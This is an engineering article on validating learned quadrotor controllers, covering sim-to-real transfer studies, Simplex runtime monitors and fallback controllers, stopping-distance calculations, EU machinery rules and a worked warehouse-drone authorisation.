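Chen and colleagues' 2024 study of the Crazyflie is a useful early guide to what makes a controller trained in simulation work on hardware. Their training method, SimpleFlight, combines five factors, two of which improve learning in simulation. First, the controller network receives velocity and a nine-number description of orientation, which is easier to learn from than the common four-number one. Second, the critic, a separate network that predicts future rewards during training, also receives the time.

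The controller does not receive the time as an input. A version that did had slightly larger errors on ten-lap flights, probably because the time input went beyond the length of the longest training run. Time is easy to forget when writing down an operating range.

The other three factors narrow the sim-to-real gap: the penalty on command changes, careful measurement of the drone with selective randomisation, and large training batches. Larger batches hardly changed the error in simulation but reduced it on the real drone, so tests in simulation alone would not have shown their value.

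Chen and colleagues put wrong values into the simulator, one at a time, and flew the resulting controllers to see which measurements matter most. With correct values and no randomisation, the mean error at medium speed was 2.8 cm.

| Quantity | 30% too high | 30% too high, randomised by ±30% | Correct, randomised by ±30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | Failed | Failed | 6.6 cm |
| Thrust coefficient | 10.7 cm | 3.5 cm | 5.0 cm |
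| Rotational inertia | 4.1 cm | 4.6 cm | 5.3 cm |
| Motor time constant | 3.6 cm | 4.4 cm | 5.7 cm |

Randomisation made the controller with the wrong thrust coefficient work, but not the one with the wrong mass, and it worsened performance in every case where the parameters were well measured. The flight tests used one network chosen at random from three training runs, so differences of a few millimetres may be due to chance.

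Later studies also support careful measurement, but they disagree about randomisation. Sun and colleagues measured their drones carefully and transferred policies without randomising the drones' physical properties. Gräfe and colleagues found that randomisation helped. In a hover test of a few seconds, their network's mean error was 28.5 cm without randomisation and 4.3 cm with it. The randomisation included varying mass by ±10% and inertia, motor dynamics and thrust by ±20%. Widening all the ranges by half raised the error to 7.1 cm and more than doubled the variation in the motor commands.

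Two differences between the studies may explain this. The first is that Gräfe and colleagues' network commands the motors directly, while the networks of Chen's and Sun's groups command total thrust and turn rates, which a conventional control loop converts to motor commands. An earlier study, *Using Simulation Optimization to Improve Zero-shot Policy Transfer of Quadrotors* (2022), supports this explanation. Gronauer, Kissel and colleagues trained 81 networks with different simulated motors and delays and flew each three times. The networks that commanded the motors directly often failed when the simulated values were far from the real ones, while those that commanded turn rates tolerated larger mismatches.

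The two studies also measure error differently. Without randomisation, Gräfe's drone was off mainly in height, which Chen and colleagues' horizontal measure leaves out.

Chen and colleagues did not vary the communication delay, which later work treats as critical. *MuJoCo-Drones-Gym* (2026) describes motor lag and command delay as usually the largest unmodelled effects on small quadrotors. The small effect of the motor time constant in the table is compatible with this, because the simulator still modelled the lag even when the time constant was 30% wrong. *Learning End-to-End Control for Omnidirectional Aerial Motion on Overactuated Tilt-rotor Quadrotors* (2026) estimates actuator, sensor and position-estimate delays from the real platform and includes them in training.

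The training method may matter less when the simulator is accurate. In *Crazyflow* (2026), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm reached tracking errors of about 1.5 cm on a slow and a fast path after less than 20 seconds of training. But when the researchers threw a drone into the air, it recovered in only 17 of 20 attempts, which is compatible with a true failure rate as high as 34%.

### A monitor and a fallback controller

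Some failures will remain after testing, so engineers can add protection that works during use. The usual arrangement is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) traces to work by Sha in 2001. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller without safety guarantees, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that chooses between them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the safe controller only has to keep the system safe, so a drone's fallback controller can stop and hover instead of finishing the path.

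The simplest monitors check fixed limits. In Gronauer and colleagues' 243 flights, a conventional controller took over when the drone tilted by more than 30° or turned faster than 800° per second. Their drone flew a small circle that needed only about 6° of tilt. The example quadrotor needs 31° to reach its claimed acceleration of 6 m/s², so a 30° limit would interrupt its normal flight.

The training settings can also indicate a limit. Gronauer and colleagues ended each simulated run when the drone was more than 25 cm from its target, so the network was never trained to recover from larger errors. Their real flights also failed once the error passed 25 cm. A monitor should switch away from the network before the robot reaches such a limit.

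Faults show up slowly in position error. If a damaged propeller causes an unwanted acceleration of 2 m/s² that the network does not correct, the drone takes 0.55 seconds to drift 30 cm. A monitor that compares measured acceleration with the model's prediction can detect the fault within a few hundredths of a second, but vibration makes it more prone to false alarms.

Other monitors check for unfamiliar states, for example by measuring the distance to the nearest training case or the network's uncertainty. Wan and colleagues caution that uncertainty describes the model, so it relates only indirectly to task performance. Unfamiliar states are also not always dangerous, since RAPTOR flew well with mismatched propellers. An unfamiliarity alarm is therefore a better reason to slow down than to abandon the flight.

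A more exact monitor predicts every state the robot could reach before a switch takes effect, and switches to the fallback controller while that controller can still recover from all of them. This may leave little time. In the earlier example, suppose a push moves the robot past 5 cm of error, where controller C stops correcting, and the fallback is controller A with its correction capped at 15 cm per second. In still air, A can recover from errors of up to 15 cm, and the robot takes 1.1 seconds to drift that far under C. A steady disturbance of 4 cm per second reduces the recoverable error to 11 cm and the time to 0.5 seconds.

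### How much room the switch needs

The distance a drone needs after its monitor detects a problem is

room = v · (t_detect + t_turn) + v²/(2a)

where v is the speed towards the obstacle, t_detect the time until the fallback takes control, t_turn the time it needs to tilt the drone for braking, and a the braking deceleration. For the example quadrotor, suppose measurement and computing take 30 ms, the monitor waits another 30 ms for three bad readings in a row, and switching takes 10 ms. Tilting takes 0.2 seconds, and the drone then brakes at 5 m/s².

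| Speed | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 0.27 m | 0.10 m | 0.37 m |
| 2 m/s | 0.54 m | 0.40 m | 0.94 m |
| 2.5 m/s | 0.68 m | 0.63 m | 1.30 m |
| 5 m/s | 1.35 m | 2.50 m | 3.85 m |

The drone also needs room for the error at which the monitor trips. With a 30 cm threshold, it needs 1.6 m in total at 2.5 m/s. Running the policy on a ground computer would add another 15 cm, because the delay would be 90 ms instead of 30 ms.

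The formula holds only if the speed stays constant until braking starts, but a failing network may be accelerating the drone towards the obstacle. In the worst case, the drone accelerates sideways at its limit of 17 m/s² for the full 0.27 seconds. It would go from 2.5 m/s to 7.1 m/s and need 6.3 m to stop. A real drone cannot tilt instantly, so the true stopping distance lies between 1.3 and 6.3 m. Engineers can measure this distance by injecting bad commands in a large, empty space.

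A fallback cannot protect a drone everywhere. In the 60 cm gap, the example drone has 15 cm of clearance on each side. If the monitor trips at 8 cm, the remaining 7 cm is enough only for sideways speeds below about 0.24 m/s, so safety in the gap has to come from the controller's accuracy.

### False alarms and faults that both controllers share

Suppose the network would crash the robot once in 1,000 flights, and the monitor catches 95% of these failures but also gives a false alarm in 1% of good flights. In 1,000 flights, it will give about ten false alarms and one real one, so operators may be tempted to turn it off.

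False alarms also carry risk, because the fallback may fail. If the drone crashes after 5% of switches to the fallback, the monitor lowers the crash rate from 1 per 1,000 flights to about 0.6. At 10%, the rate rises to about 1.1, and the drone would be safer without the monitor. Waiting for more bad readings before switching reduces false alarms, but at 2.5 m/s the drone travels another 2.5 cm for every extra 10 ms. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes designs in which the safe controller passes some information to the complex one to avoid unnecessary switches.

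The fallback controller needs its own tests with the robot's real load and battery, and in real wind. Huang's PID controller, with gains from a much smaller drone, crashed every time in wind and would have been a dangerous fallback. Taking over in mid-manoeuvre is also harder than starting from hover. A walking humanoid may have no safe command while one foot is in the air, since cutting the power makes it fall.

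A fallback controller also offers little protection against a fault in something both controllers use. If the position estimate jumps by a metre, a conventional controller will fly to the wrong place just as a network would. *GURU* identifies software faults shared by identical copies as the main concern in nuclear control systems, and diverse designs as the established defence. This suggests giving a drone's monitor at least one sensor that the network does not use.

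Engineers should test the monitor by deliberately causing faults. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, a workshop report by Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), describes a robot arm for grasping space debris, with 20 formal requirements. Run-time monitors detected the faults researchers injected. Hardware tests also revealed limitations in requirements that had seemed satisfied in simulation.

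### What rules and standards ask for

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027. Manufacturers must meet the regulation's health and safety requirements before selling a machine. An amendment in force since July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), requires the European Commission to add requirements for high-risk AI. According to the *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), a memorandum from Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy, these will cover matters such as risk management, data, documentation and human oversight, and must apply from 2 August 2028.

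Under the memorandum, AI in machinery must meet two conditions to count as high-risk. It must be a safety component or be able to endanger people or property if it malfunctions. The machine must also belong to a listed category that requires third-party assessment, even if manufacturers can avoid that assessment by following harmonised standards. AI used only for performance or convenience does not count.

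A learned controller that could swing a heavy arm into a worker would seem to meet the first condition, but if the machine is not on the list, it is not high-risk under this definition. The general safety requirements still apply. No AI-specific machinery standards exist so far, but manufacturers may rely on standards written for the AI Act, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). The UK government expects few current machines to reach the high-risk threshold.

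The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, sets requirements for robots and the cells they work in, including protective functions such as emergency stops and speed limits. These functions can contain a bad motion whatever caused it, but the standard does not explain how to validate a neural network that follows a path. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, gives non-binding guidance on using AI within safety functions and on using conventional functions to supervise AI.

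According to *GURU*, guidance from the European and US aviation regulators and a joint SAE and EUROCAE standard in development place learned components in a development process with independent verification. The European Union's 2026 amendment also requires certain new aviation rules on AI safety components to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account. None of these documents gives a tracking error or number of flights that would make a learned controller acceptable, so the manufacturer has to choose and justify those figures.

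### A worked decision for one drone

Suppose a company wants to use the example quadrotor to photograph warehouse shelves. The company claims that the drone stays within 30 cm of any smooth path at speeds up to 2.5 m/s, with up to 150 g of added load, in draughts of up to 2 m/s.

The controller passed both simulators and the firmware test. It then flew 299 randomly drawn paths at up to 2 m/s without a load, and its largest error was 22 cm. With 95% confidence, at least 99% of such flights stay within 22 cm. Engineers also injected faults at random moments in 59 further flights. The fallback recovered every time within 1.2 m, though the longest recovery took more than the calculated 0.94 m. The fallback could not replace the network because its error on the same paths reached 41 cm.

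The evidence has several gaps. The drone made only 20 flights above 2 m/s. In one of ten flights with the 150 g load, the error reached 34 cm, which disproves the claim for loaded flight. All the flights used the same drone, although the company has four. In simulation, an adversary crashed the drone with a 3° tilt-sensor error. The largest error measured so far is 1.5°, but the fallback uses the same sensor.

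The company should therefore reject the original claim and permit a narrower use. The tested drone may fly without a load at up to 2 m/s, in draughts like those in the tests. It must stay 1.5 m from shelves and walls, which allows for the 30 cm threshold and the 1.2 m recovery. The other three drones need their own thrust measurements and test flights first.

People should stay out of the aisle. The tests put the chance of a switch at no more than 1% per flight, and the chance that a recovery needs more than 1.2 m at no more than 5%. Multiplying these limits gives at most one long recovery in 2,000 flights on average, or one every 100 days at 20 flights a day. The confidence that both limits hold is only 90%, and the second applies only if real failures resemble the injected ones.

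### Changes that require retesting

The permission should name the exact weights, firmware, settings and hardware.

| Change | Repeat |
|---|---|
| Network weights | All five stages and the full set of random flights |
| Firmware or onboard computer | Command comparison, delay measurement, low-energy tests and random flights |
| Payload, motors or propellers | Physical measurements, simulation, low-energy tests, random flights and fallback tests |
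| Monitor limits or fallback gains | Replay of old logs and injected-fault flights |
| Faster paths or stronger wind | Gradual widening, random flights and fallback tests in the new range |

Propeller guards add only 4 g to Gräfe and colleagues' 40 g drone, but they nearly double its inertia about the vertical axis. Chen and colleagues' controller tolerated a 30% error in inertia, but their results don't cover an error of almost 100%.

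According to the certification company Nemko, anyone who modifies a machine in a way its manufacturer did not foresee, and so creates a new hazard or increases a risk, takes on the manufacturer's duties under the Machinery Regulation. These duties include a full conformity assessment.

Some updates need much less work. If new firmware changes only the colour of a status light, and replaying the old logs produces identical commands with identical timing, the engineer has good grounds to keep the earlier flight results. If any command differs, the engineer has to explain why before the drone flies again.
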